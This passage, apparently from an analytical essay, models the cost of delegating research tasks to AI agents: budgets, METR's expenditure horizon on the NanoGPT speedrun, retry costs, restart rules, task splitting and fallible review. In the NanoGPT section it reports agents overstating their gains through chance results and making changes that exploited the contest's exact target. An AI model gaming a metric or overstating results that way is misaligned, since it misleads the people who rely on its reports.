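Some of the gains also relied on free checking of answers. A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, and in half the runs the model received automatic feedback on whether each submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. A lab whose researchers have to judge each answer should expect to pay for their time to get the larger gain.

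*Beyond Success Rate* found a similar contrast within computer security. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, agents succeeded more often when they had more money and tokens available for each task. On BOTS v1, a defensive benchmark, extra money made no meaningful difference, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score while spending less than some weaker agents. A lab therefore has to measure how budget affects success on its own kind of work.

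McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually gain more from large budgets. The improvement came mainly from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, and only sometimes from using fewer tokens. A budget that was large enough to test one generation of models can therefore be too small to show what the next generation can do.

Under the basic identity, a larger budget lowers the cost per completed task only if it raises the success probability by a larger percentage than it raises the combined cost of an attempt and its check. Suppose the lab doubles the example agent's budget on a 10-hour task from $150 to $300. With the $300 check, each attempt now costs $600 instead of $450, a third more, so the success rate must rise from 50% to at least 67% to justify the larger budget. If it rises only to 60%, a completed task costs $1,000 instead of $900.

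If the check cost $900, however, the same change would lower the cost of a finished task from $2,100 to $2,000. Expensive checks favor long, careful attempts, because every failed attempt wastes a check. A smaller budget can be better when checks are cheap. With a $300 check, if the example agent still succeeded 45% of the time on $75, a finished task would cost $833, less than at the original budget. The budget at which an agent's performance plateaus, where METR measures its horizon, is therefore not necessarily the cheapest one for finishing a task.

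The success rate and the attempt cost must therefore come from the same runs. Combining the 50% success rate of the $150 attempts with the price of the $75 attempts would give $750 per finished task, a figure the agent doesn't achieve at either budget. In a July note on measures of ability, METR (2026) adds that cutting off long runs afterward is a fair substitute for separate runs at each budget only if agents would behave the same way in both cases. An agent may plan differently if it expects to work for a week rather than a day.

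### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR proposed a measure that includes the budget. An agent's *expenditure horizon* on a problem is the amount of money at which the agent and a human make equal progress. Below that amount the agent achieves more, and above it the human does.

The measure assumes that agents make fast early progress and then stall, while people keep improving. Wijk et al. (2025) found this pattern in *RE-Bench* when they gave experts and earlier AI agents the same machine-learning research problems. With two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, they scored twice as high as the agents.

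METR tried out the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes in more than 80 steps. Two of the most prolific contributors told METR they recalled spending 142 hours on six improvements that added up to 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates of the effort behind other improvements and arrived at about 16 hours per 1%, which is roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

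The true number of human hours could be much higher. One of the two contributors also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking about and discussing ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds about 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that the six improvements took on average.

METR then had six models work alone on the problem, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had constant access to 32 GPUs. Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its setup was wasteful, but a token bill can still badly understate the cost of research. If the example agent's $150 covered only tokens and experiments made up 80% of the full bill, an attempt would cost $750. A finished 10-hour task would then cost $2,100, which is more than the human's $1,500 unless the human also needed expensive experiments. The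 speedrun contributors didn't, since each had spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records.

The agents' own results overstated their progress. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants will find some that were faster only by chance. When METR reran each claimed improvement at least 40 times, the gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. The other four models had expenditure horizons between about $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon and made training about 1.5% faster, while GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and made it about 1% faster.

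The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth merging. They praised GPT-5.5's overhaul of how training data is loaded, but rejected changes that worked only because they exploited the contest's exact target.

At the expenditure horizon, a dollar spent on the agent has bought as much progress as a dollar spent on people, so the agent's effective labor rate, before the cost of checking its work, equals the human wage of $150 an hour. Beyond the horizon, the rate is higher. Opus 4.8's gain of 1.5% was worth about 24 hours of human work, so if its run used the full $10,000, each of those hours cost over $400.

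The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. If people needed only $1,000 for a 1% gain, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120 and GPT-5.5's to $160. At $10,000 per 1%, the horizons would be $14,400 and $9,400. METR's finding that some models produced real gains and others produced none is therefore firmer evidence than any single horizon.

### Why running an agent twice doesn't double the gain

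Even if $1,000 spent on an agent achieves more than $1,000 spent on a human, a lab can't keep buying progress at that price. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) explain why by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree and the agent to a robot that picks quickly but can't reach the high branches. People pick more slowly but can reach every apple. Once the robot has cleared the low branches, running it again achieves almost nothing.

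In the model, λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach. Spending on the agent and on humans is x_A and x_H, and r_A and r_H are the rates at which that spending finds apples. The share of apples left on the tree is

share left = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

The first term covers the low apples, which both the agent and humans can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only humans can pick. Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the apples and has a rate of 1 per $1,000 spent, while humans have a rate of 0.1 per $1,000. With $3,000, the agent picks 28.5% of all the apples and humans pick 25.9%. A second $3,000 for the agent adds only 1.4 percentage points. The agent and humans pick equal shares at about $3,400, which is the expenditure horizon in this example.

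A lab should stop paying for the agent well before its spending reaches the horizon, the budget at which the agent has lost its whole advantage. The best time to switch is when the next dollar would achieve as much with a human as with the agent, which happens here after $1,350. By then the agent has picked 22% of the apples, which would have cost about $2,500 with human labor.

The model also implies that an agent's measured ability depends on who has worked on the problem before. Earlier human work leaves both easy and hard improvements to find, but earlier agent work leaves mostly hard ones. METR's starting point already contained some AI-made improvements, which would have shortened the horizons METR measured.

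### What it adds to a pass/fail horizon

A time horizon, such as success on half of 10-hour tasks, counts a run that nearly reaches the pass mark the same as one that achieves nothing. The expenditure horizon uses the size of the improvement, which lets METR tell models apart with fewer runs. It also measures tokens, experiments and human labor in the same unit and shows how quickly the return on further spending falls, neither of which a time horizon does.

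This measure applies to a narrower range of work, however. The problem needs a numerical score that is easy to verify and improves fairly steadily, which excludes much research. METR also measured agents working alone, while many researchers work alongside them. If agents come to outperform people at every budget, the curves will never cross and the measure will stop working. METR's July note suggests that comparing the cost of reaching the same score with agents and with people would still be informative.

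The NanoGPT results are also out of date. METR had not tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric...*, and GPT-6 Astra came later still. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 follows fewer dead ends than its predecessor and needs 26% fewer steps for similar performance.

Cheaper runs alone would change the expenditure horizon very little. In the apple-picking example, making the agent 26% cheaper raises the horizon from $3,400 to $3,500, while letting it reach 40% of the apples instead of 30% raises it to $5,100. The Decoder also reports that Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI must work out the rules of unfamiliar games, while Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%. That improvement is a better reason than the saving in steps to expect longer expenditure horizons from newer models, although playing games is very different from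 optimizing a training program.

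## What failed attempts add to the cost

The basic identity divides by the success probability p because a finished task takes 1/p attempts on average. Only the last attempt succeeds, so each finished task includes an average of 1/p − 1 failed attempts. For the example agent, this is one failed attempt per success on 10-hour tasks and 3.3 on 40-hour tasks.

Without the cost of checking, the identity reduces to the cost-of-pass, the expected cost of a correct answer. Erol and colleagues used this measure to judge techniques that spend more on each answer to try to raise p. In majority voting, a model answers several times and the most common answer is used. In self-refinement, the model revises its own answer. In most cases, neither technique improved accuracy enough to justify its cost. Better models reduced the cost-of-pass far more, roughly halving it every few months on hard quantitative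 problems between May 2024 and February 2025.

### The longest task worth retrying

Each attempt costs the example agent 10% of the human price. Assuming for now that checking is free, retrying is cheaper than hiring a human if the agent needs fewer than ten tries on average, which requires a success rate above 10%. The log-odds of a 10% chance are 2.2 below those of an even chance. The agent's log-odds fall by 0.6 each time the task length doubles, so its success rate drops to 10% after 3.66 doublings from the 10-hour horizon, at about 127 hours. A human would charge $19,000 for a task that long, the same as ten attempts at $1,900 each.

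That is more than three working weeks, a surprisingly long limit for an agent with a 10-hour horizon. It comes from the shape of the logistic curve. With the same 50% horizon, the success rate reaches 10% at 74 hours on the Weibull curve with k = 0.6, and at 33 hours under a constant hazard. For a task of t hours and a horizon of h hours, the expected numbers of tries are

logistic: 1 + (t/h)^0.87

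Weibull: 2^((t/h)^0.6)

constant hazard: 2^(t/h)

On the logistic curve, the number of tries needed grows slightly more slowly than the length of the task. Under a constant hazard, the number of tries doubles with every extra 10 hours, so a 127-hour task would take about 6,500 tries instead of the ten it takes on the logistic curve.

*Agent Economics* (Stakenborg, 2026) works out what a constant hazard would mean for selling AI agents. In this model, the agent has a half-life of 5 hours and takes 80 steps for each hour of human work. Each step costs $0.22, plus a surcharge that grows with the length of the agent's history. A human costs $150 an hour, and reviewing the agent's output adds a small charge. The human's cost rises linearly with task length, while the expected number of tries the agent needs doubles with every 5 hours of task length, so the agent eventually costs more than the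 human.

On an 8-hour task, the AI needs three tries on average and costs $597 per success, about half the human's $1,200. On a 16-hour task, it needs nine tries on average and costs $3,286, compared with $2,400 for the human. The two costs are equal at about 14 hours. For an 80-hour task, the model gives an average of 65,536 tries and a cost of about $125 million, compared with $12,000 for a human.

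Ord, whose half-life analysis Stakenborg had used, replied that the hazard probably falls as a task goes on. More agents would then finish long tasks, and running an agent many times would be less hopeless than in the model. The effect is large, as the table shows. It keeps Stakenborg's prices and 5-hour horizon, leaves out the review charge, and changes only the survival curve.

| Task length | Human | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic, slope 0.6 |
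|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $1,200 | $507 | $419 | $418 |
| 16 hours | $2,400 | $3,235 | $1,417 | $1,315 |
| 40 hours | $6,000 | $243,000 | $10,600 | $6,700 |
| 80 hours | $12,000 | $125 million | $73,700 | $22,900 |

On every curve, the agent eventually costs more than a human as tasks get longer. This happens at a task length of about 14 hours under a constant hazard, 26 hours on the Weibull curve and 35 hours on the logistic curve. For an 80-hour task, the agent costs about twice as much as a human on the logistic curve, but about ten thousand times as much under a constant hazard.

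How much cheaper computing helps also depends on the curve. Stakenborg argued that only a longer half-life, not cheaper computing, can make long tasks affordable. Under a constant hazard, raising the half-life from 1 hour to 5 cuts the tries needed for an 8-hour task from 256 to 3, which saves far more than a 25-fold cut in the price of a step. On the logistic curve, the same improvement cuts the tries only from 7 to 2.5, so the price cut reduces the cost by a factor about nine times as large. A constant hazard fits METR's results poorly, which makes the argument against relying on cheaper computing much weaker.

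If each attempt costs a fixed share of the human price, doubling the horizon doubles the length of the longest task worth delegating with retries. This is because the number of tries on all three curves depends only on the ratio of task length to horizon. Stakenborg expected a much bigger jump, from between 12 and 16 hours to between 40 and 60, but the model's formula gives about 27 hours.

The 5-hour half-life was up to date when Stakenborg wrote in February 2026, but by November Faisal reported horizons of about a working week. With a 40-hour half-life and the same prices, the break-even would be about 106 hours, even with a constant hazard.

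A constant hazard may still be right for rigid procedures in which every step has to work and the agent can't go back. In *When Is Smaller Greener?*, Siraj and Barbati (2026) compare a model that gets 95% of steps right with one that gets 99% right. Over 20 steps, the first finishes 36% of tasks and the second 82%, so they need an average of 2.8 and 1.2 attempts per success. If the first model uses a tenth of the energy per step, it uses about a quarter as much energy per finished task. This advantage disappears when tasks reach about 56 steps.

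Siraj and Barbati tested this kind of prediction with 15 open-weight models on two synthetic agent tasks, measuring the chips' energy use. The formula put the crossover in the right range for 72 of the 88 pairings in which they observed one. At 20 steps, a model with 3 billion parameters used a tenth as much energy per finished task as one with 27 billion. At 100 steps, a model with 1.7 billion used almost four times as much as one with 8 billion. Research tasks usually leave more room to notice and repair a mistake than these synthetic tasks did.

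### Failed tasks are the harder ones

All these figures assume that a failed task is as likely to succeed on the next try as it was on the first. It is usually less likely to, because the tasks that fail are disproportionately the hard ones.

Suppose the example agent faces 240 ten-hour tasks. It always succeeds on 80, never succeeds on another 80, and has an even chance on the remaining 80, so its average success rate is still 50%. METR's tasks divided roughly this way for GPT-5 near its 50% horizon.

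| Try | Tasks attempted | Newly finished | Finished so far | Attempts per added completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 240 | 120 | 50% | 2 |
| Second | 120 | 20 | 58% | 6 |
| Third | 100 | 10 | 63% | 10 |
| Fourth | 90 | 5 | 65% | 18 |

After the first round, 80 of the 120 unfinished tasks are impossible for the agent, and the other 40 have a 50% chance of success. The agent therefore finishes only 20 in the second round, which raises completion to 58%. If every task had an independent 50% chance on each attempt, completion would have reached 75%. Each completion in the second round takes six attempts, which cost $900 at $150 each. A lab that kept retrying until every task was done would never stop, because the agent can't complete 80 of them.

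Data from coding agents suggest that the three-way split, if anything, understates how much the outcome depends on the task. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analyzed 147,002 runs by four combinations of model and scaffold on real software issues. They calculated an intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 if attempts at the same task nearly always end the same way and 0 if the task makes no difference. It was between 0.71 and 0.82 for the four combinations, compared with 0.67 for the three-way split.

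Part of this difficulty comes from the task, not the agent. Srinivasan and colleagues compared two scaffolds running the same model on 7,102 shared issues. One solved 47% and the other 33%, but their success rates on individual issues had a rank correlation of 0.67. Switching scaffolds after a failure would therefore help somewhat more than rerunning the same one, but many of the same tasks would still fail.

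### The retry tax

*The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) proves that differences between tasks always push the cost in this direction. The proof concerns a lab that restarts each failed task from scratch, tells the agent nothing about earlier tries, and stops at the first success or after a fixed number of tries, called the cap. It assumes that each task has its own success probability P that never changes, that tries at the same task are otherwise independent, and that every try costs the same.

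Let μ be the average of P over all tasks and Var its variance, which measures how much tasks differ. A task fails its first try with probability 1 − P, so hard tasks count for more among the failures. The average success probability of the tasks that reach a second try is

E[P(1 − P)] / E[1 − P] = μ − Var / (1 − μ)

where E stands for the average over all tasks. The second try is less likely to succeed than the first whenever tasks differ at all. In the three-way split, μ is 1/2 and Var is 1/6, which gives 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, the one-in-six success rate of the second round. The same reasoning applies to the tasks left after each further failure.

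The marginal cost of a completion is the attempt cost divided by the success rate on the tasks still unfinished. That success rate can only fall or stay level from one try to the next, so the marginal cost can only rise or stay level. The average cost per completion therefore can't be lower than with a single try. With a cap of two tries per task, it is higher by a fraction equal to the variance in success probability across tasks divided by the share of tasks completed, or 29% for the three-way split. Huang calls this increase the retry tax. It disappears only if every task has the same success probability.

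To see how large the effect is in practice, Huang used existing runs, including some that Bai and colleagues had released, in which GPT-5 attempted each of 500 software issues four times. Huang arranged each issue's four runs in every possible order, stopped each sequence at its first success, and averaged the results.

| Cap on tries | Completed | Spent per task | Average cost per completion | Cost of each added completion |
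|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | $0.42 | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | $0.61 | $0.92 | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | $0.77 | $1.13 | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | $0.93 | $1.32 | $10.14 |

The success rate among unfinished issues fell from 59.7% on the first try to about 16% on the second, 7% on the third and 5% on the fourth. If every issue had kept a 59.7% chance on each try, four tries would have completed 97% of them. Attempts at the leftover issues also cost more, about $0.48 each compared with $0.42 in the first round, but this explains only a small part of the rise in cost per completed issue.

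The average cost per completion understates the cost of the last completions. With four tries, the average is $1.32, but the completions added by the fourth try cost $10.14 each.

Across 12 other combinations of coding model, scaffold and settings, Huang also found that four tries typically cost more per completion than one, by 77%. For four agents handling airline and telecom customers, the increase was 24%. The coding results all come from the same 500 issues, so they are not fully independent of each other. All the figures rely on a program that immediately reports whether a try succeeded.

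### When to stop retrying

A rising marginal cost is no reason to avoid retries if the completions are worth it. Let V be the value of a completed task, Q the share of tasks completed under a given cap, and B the average spending per task. The lab wants the cap that makes V × Q − B as large as possible. Allowing one more try adds V times the extra completions and subtracts the extra spending, so the try pays for itself if

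V ≥ extra spending / extra completions

The right-hand side is the marginal cost. Under Huang's assumptions it never falls as the cap rises, so the lab can raise the cap one try at a time and stop before the first try whose marginal cost exceeds V. For GPT-5's software issues, a completion worth $5 justifies two tries, and one worth $8 justifies three. A fourth try is worthwhile if a completion is worth more than $10.14.

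If a human will finish whatever the agent can't, V is the price of having a human do the task, because each task the agent completes saves that amount. If the task isn't worth that price, V is what the result is worth to the lab, which can be much less.

At $150 an hour, $10.14 pays for about four minutes of a developer's time, and few real software issues can be fixed that quickly. So when tokens are the only expense and a program checks the results, retries add to the cost but rarely enough to decide whether to use the AI. The added cost becomes serious once a person has to check every try, because the fourth round takes about 21 tries for each additional task completed.

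For the example agent's 10-hour tasks, V is $1,500. With free checks and the three-way split, each added completion costs $300 in the first round, $900 in the second, $1,500 in the third and $2,700 in the fourth. The lab should therefore try each task up to twice before handing it to a researcher. A third try would break even, because its cost per added completion equals V. Including the researcher's work on tasks the agent fails to finish, the average cost is $850 per task, compared with $300 under the basic identity, which assumes independent tries.

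If each check costs $300, the second round costs $2,700 per added completion and is no longer worthwhile. Making one AI attempt and giving the task to a researcher if it fails costs an average of $1,200 per task, not the $900 that the identity gives, so the saving over human labor falls from 40% to 20%. Using success rates averaged over many tasks can therefore make the saving from delegation look twice as large as it is.

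Knowing in advance which tasks are hopeless for the agent would save money. If checks were free, a lab that sent the impossible third straight to researchers would pay $150 for each easy task, $300 on average for each uncertain one and $1,500 for each impossible one. The average across all tasks is $650, which is $200 less than retrying blindly. Erol and colleagues' measure gives this average when it takes the cheaper of agent and human for each problem separately.

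At the 127-hour limit, a first try costs a tenth of the human price and succeeds a tenth of the time, so by the stopping rule it breaks even however the successes are spread over the tasks. Retries break even only if all tasks of that length are equally hard. If the agent always succeeds at a tenth of them and always fails at the rest, every retry is wasted.

A lab that has records of repeated runs can choose its cap directly from them, as Huang does. James Murphy's working paper *Restart Economics for AI Agents* (September 2026) extends this approach. According to Huang, Murphy replays recorded runs under different restart rules and includes the cost of checking and of a fallback for tasks the agent can't finish. Murphy also tests each rule on data not used to select it, which matters because the best of many rules will look better than it is on the data used to choose it.

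### Feedback and early stopping

Huang's theorem covers retries in which the agent starts over with no knowledge of its earlier attempts. An agent that learns why it failed may do much better. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared up to five independent tries with up to five tries that each included feedback on the previous ones. On 28 specialist reasoning tasks, independent tries solved at most about 14%, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% with feedback. A try with feedback uses more tokens because the model must read the earlier tries, but success often came early enough that the same spending solved more tasks.

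In these experiments, the feedback came from failed tests, graders' verdicts, or a second model that wrote a critique. Models fixed far more of the failed requirements when the critic had seen the grading criteria. A research lab seldom has such criteria, so a researcher may have to work out what went wrong. Models also varied widely in how much they gained from feedback. Some resubmitted the same answer, and others fixed the reported faults but broke something that had worked. On one coding benchmark, the best and worst models were 11 percentage points apart with independent tries and 52 points apart with feedback.

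Stopping bad runs early would also make failures cheaper. Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether a run's outcome can be predicted from its first 20,000 tokens. The early steps helped a little when comparing attempts at different issues. But when the predictors compared a successful and a failed attempt at the same issue, they picked the successful one about half the time, no better than chance. This held for simple counts of the agent's actions and for a small language model trained for the purpose. The predictors had learned only to recognize hard issues, which a lab can do to some extent before paying for a run.

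With a total budget of 75,000 tokens per issue, restarting the lower-scoring half of runs at 20,000 tokens solved 5 to 8 percentage points fewer issues than letting every run continue. A restart discards what the agent has learned about the code and leaves fewer tokens for the second attempt. Continuing solved more issues at a lower average cost in 216 of 224 combinations of budget and threshold.

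A restart rule has to compare the current run's chance of success with that of a fresh run on the remaining budget, as *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) proposes. Even a low chance of success doesn't justify a restart if a fresh run would do no better. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) evaluated restart rules offline on 60 runs. Rules based on estimates of these chances restarted early and raised expected success by about 5 percentage points over never restarting. Some language models asked to find the point of failure placed it so late that a fresh run could no longer finish.

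### Splitting a task into checked steps

Restarting is expensive partly because it discards good work along with bad. If a lab can check a task partway through, it needs to repeat only the part that failed. For example, a 40-hour task might divide into four 10-hour pieces, with the example agent retrying each piece until it passes a free check. Attempts at the whole task cost $600 each and succeed 23% of the time, so a finished task costs about $2,590. Attempts at a piece cost $150 each and succeed half the time, so a finished piece costs $300 and all four cost $1,200.

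The saving comes from the checks, not from the shorter pieces. On the logistic curve, if the agent did four 10-hour pieces in a row and nobody checked until the end, all four would be right only 6% of the time, compared with 23% for a single 40-hour attempt.

Splitting a task into more pieces wastes fewer hours but adds handoffs, in which someone has to specify the next piece, pass on what the agent needs to know and fit the results together. The table gives the cost of the 40-hour task, which a human would do for $6,000, at two prices per handoff: a tenth of an hour's pay, which is Stakenborg's figure, and a full hour's pay.

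| Number of pieces | Length of each | With $15 handoffs | With $150 handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 hours | $2,590 | $2,590 |
| 4 | 10 hours | $1,245 | $1,650 |
| 12 | 3 hours 20 minutes | $997 | $2,480 |
| 40 | 1 hour | $1,267 | $6,530 |

Splitting the task into about a dozen pieces is best when handoffs are cheap. If each handoff takes an hour of a researcher's time, four pieces is best, and splitting the task into one-hour pieces would cost more than hiring a human to do all of it.

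Stakenborg was more pessimistic, and estimated that the best split of a 24-hour task, into four to eight pieces, would still cost one to two times the human price. The model's figures give a much lower cost. Six 4-hour tasks at $195 each come to $1,170, and five handoffs at $15 each add $75, for a total of $1,245, about a third of the human's $3,600. To match the human price, each handoff would have to cost nearly $500, or more than three hours of someone's time. That could happen if the agent working on a late piece needs to understand everything that came before it. The main uncertainty in the price of a split task is therefore how much context each piece requires.

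Differences in difficulty also reduce the saving from splitting. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that half of all tasks have a half-life of 50 hours and half have one of 3.5 hours, and that each piece has the same half-life as its task. The agent still succeeds on about 50% of 10-hour pieces overall. But four such pieces cost $690 on the easier tasks and $4,350 on the harder ones, an average of about $2,520 instead of $1,200. Splitting is still most valuable on the harder tasks, where completing 40 hours of work in a single attempt would take more than 2,700 tries.

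Experiments with coding agents support keeping partial work. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a system that stops runs likely to fail and gives their code edits to the next attempt. Srinivasan and colleagues report that, with one model, this raised the share of issues solved from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting from nothing raised it only to 66.8%. The system used between 20.5% and 43.8% more tokens, so each additional solved issue took roughly as many tokens as four to eight ordinary attempts.

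These edits were unfinished, and nobody had checked them. The system stops a run only after the agent has gone five steps without another edit. When it stopped runs immediately, it lost 18.8% of the good runs it had interrupted by mistake, compared with 8.8% when it waited. *SPROUT* (2026), a method for training software agents, restores earlier states of a failed attempt. The model analyzes why the attempt failed and which progress is worth keeping, then branches off from a point where success still looks possible.

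Some tasks can't be divided this way. Stakenborg's examples are system architecture, strategic planning and novel research, in which an early choice makes sense only in light of what comes later. A lab can check whether a data pipeline runs before training a model on the data, but it may not find out that the experiment addressed the wrong question until the results are in. For such work, the price of the whole task applies, and the shape of the success curve matters again.

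Retrying also requires that the agent can return to where it started. Wang (2026), in *Computing with Agentic Oracles*, uses the term goal loss for an action, such as deleting the only copy of a dataset, that puts the goal out of reach unless someone can restore an earlier state. Suppose each step succeeds 90% of the time, fails harmlessly 9% of the time and causes a goal loss 1% of the time. If the agent can retry harmless failures without limit, it completes a step with probability 0.90 / 0.91, or 98.9%, and 20 steps with probability 80%. Making a backup before each risky step can raise that figure, though spending more on retries can't.

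## What checking adds to the cost

A lab can retry failed attempts only if it knows which ones failed, so it has to check every attempt. Each check of the example agent's work costs 20% of the human price, which raises the cost of a finished task from 0.1/p to 0.3/p of the human price. That shortens the longest task worth delegating from 127 hours to about 27. The limit is the same if the lab makes one attempt and gives the task to a researcher when it fails. The cost is then 0.3 + (1 − p) of the human price, which, like 0.3/p, is below 1 only if p is above 0.3.

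| Checking cost, as a share of the human price | Break-even success rate | Longest task worth delegating |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 127 hours |
| 5% | 15% | 74 hours |
| 10% | 20% | 50 hours |
| 20% | 30% | 27 hours |
| 40% | 50% | 10 hours |

On long tasks, most of the checking budget is spent on failed attempts. The example agent needs 4.3 attempts on average to complete a 40-hour task, and each check costs $1,200. The lab therefore spends about $4,000 per finished task checking the 3.3 attempts that fail, which is two-thirds of the $6,000 a human would charge for the whole job.

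Spotting failures quickly would remove much of this cost. If a reviewer could reject a bad attempt in a tenth of the time needed to approve a good one, a finished 40-hour task would cost about $4,200 instead of $7,800, and the longest task worth delegating would rise from 27 hours to 77. Reviewers can quickly reject code that crashes, but not an experiment that runs cleanly and reaches the wrong conclusion.

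### When checks cost more than computing

Cheaper tokens do little to lower the cost of a finished task when most of that cost is checking. A finished 10-hour task costs $900 with the example agent. A tenfold fall in the price of an attempt would reduce that to $630, while a tenfold fall in the price of a check would reduce it to $360. If attempts cost 3% of the human price, as METR's run data suggest, making them free would save only $90 per finished task.

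With lower token prices, the lab could keep spending $150 per attempt and buy ten times as much computing, instead of saving $135. If that raised the success rate from 50% to more than 71%, it would reduce the cost of a finished task more than taking the savings would.

Stakenborg reached a similar conclusion after revising the *Agent Economics* model. Ord had suggested that if the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, the cost of human checking might limit the use of agents before the cost of computing does. The revised model uses a Weibull curve with k = 0.7 and adds a review of each attempt that takes 20% of the task's length, at $150 an hour. For each hour of task length, an attempt costs $17.60 in computing and $30 in review, so review makes up 63% of the total. Stakenborg estimates that the share would be between 45% and 70% under other plausible prices and review times.

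| 50% horizon | Task length | Computing | Review | Total | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 8 hours | $369 | $629 | $998 | $1,200 |
| 5 hours | 40 hours | $13,700 | $23,400 | $37,200 | $6,000 |
| 40 hours | 40 hours | $1,408 | $2,400 | $3,808 | $6,000 |
| 40 hours | 80 hours | $4,340 | $7,400 | $11,740 | $12,000 |

With a 5-hour horizon and no review, the agent is cheaper than a human on tasks of up to about 25 hours. Review lowers this limit to about 10 hours. Free computing would raise it only to about 17 hours, because the reviewer would still have to read every failed attempt. For a 40-hour task, an agent with free computing needs a 50% horizon of at least 12 hours for review to cost less than paying a human to do the work. If review takes 30% of the task's length, the horizon must be at least 18 hours.

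These results depend on the 20% figure, which is an assumption both in Stakenborg's model and for the example agent. They also depend on the assumption that the reviewer is always right.

### Checks that make mistakes

A real check can reject good work or accept bad work. Let s be the share of good attempts that the check accepts and f the share of bad attempts that it accepts. A perfect check has s = 100% and f = 0%. Suppose the example agent's work goes through a check with s = 95% and f = 10%.

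Out of 200 attempts at 10-hour tasks, 100 are good and 100 are bad. The check accepts 95 of the good ones and 10 of the bad ones, so 10 of the 105 accepted results are wrong, or 9.5%. In general,

share of accepted results that are wrong = f(1 − p) / (sp + f(1 − p))

The share of accepted results that are wrong depends on the agent as well as the check. On 40-hour tasks, only about 46 of 200 attempts are good, so the reviewer sees much more bad work than before. At the same error rates, the reviewer accepts 44 of the good attempts and 15 of the 154 bad ones, which makes 26% of accepted results wrong.

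The 200 attempts at 10-hour tasks cost $90,000, including checks. Dividing by the 105 accepted results gives $857 each, but only 95 are correct, and each of those costs $947. The corrected formula is

cost per truly completed task = (attempt cost + checking cost) / (s × p)

| Task length | Accepted results that are wrong | Cost per hour of accepted work | Cost per hour of correct work |
|---|---|---|---|
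| 2 hours | 2.5% | $58 | $59 |
| 10 hours | 9.5% | $86 | $95 |
| 40 hours | 26% | $152 | $205 |

A lab that never discovers its errors would think it was paying $86 an hour for 10-hour tasks, compared with $90 with a perfect check, so a lax check would look like a saving. On 40-hour tasks, the agent would seem to cost about the same as a human, although correct work from the agent costs over a third more.

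The corrected formula doesn't include f, the rate of accepting bad work. Accepting a wrong result saves the cost of further attempts at that task but leaves one fewer task correctly finished, and the two effects cancel. By this measure, not checking at all would be cheapest. Without checks, 200 attempts cost $30,000 and produce 100 correct results, at $300 each, and 100 wrong ones that nobody can tell from the correct ones. Checking is worth paying for only because wrong results do damage, which the formula doesn't measure.

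Retrying rejected tasks raises the share of accepted results that are wrong. In the earlier example of 240 ten-hour tasks, the agent always completes a third, never completes a third, and has an even chance on each of the rest. After one attempt at each task, 9.5% of accepted results are wrong. The agent can't do most of the tasks the lab then retries, so 29% of the results accepted in the second round are wrong, and 46% in the third. If the lab kept going until it had accepted a result for every task, all 80 impossible tasks would end with a wrong one. Capping retries therefore limits errors as well as spending.

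A second reviewer could catch many of these errors. Suppose the second reviewer has the same s and f as the first, checks every result the first accepts, and makes mistakes independently. On 10-hour tasks, the share of wrong results falls from 9.5% to 1.1%, and the cost per correct result rises from $947 to about $1,350, still below the human's $1,500. On 40-hour tasks, the share falls from 26% to 3.5%, and the cost rises from $8,200 to $10,300. Two people with the same training are likely to miss some of the same flaws, so the real improvement would be smaller.

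Fallible checks also reduce the benefit of splitting a long task. With perfect checks at the usual price, a 40-hour task costs $7,800 as a single piece and $4,050 as four 10-hour pieces with $150 handoffs. With the fallible check, each accepted 10-hour piece has a 9.5% chance of being wrong, so all four are right 67% of the time, compared with 74% for a single accepted attempt at the whole task. If one wrong piece makes the whole result wrong, a correct result from the split task costs about $5,800, slightly less than the human's $6,000.

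### What expert review costs

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-documented figures on the cost of review. It describes OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work in 44 occupations. Experts compared the models' output, such as reports and spreadsheets, with another professional's work on the same task. On the 220 tasks used for the cost estimates, a professional needed an average of 404 minutes, worth $361 at typical wages. Reviewing a model's output took 109 minutes (27% of that time) and cost $86 (24% of that amount).

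Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that an expert tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the task alone if the result isn't good enough. With w for the model's win rate, the share of its outputs that graders rated better than the human's, the expected cost is

model cost + review cost + (1 − w) × human cost

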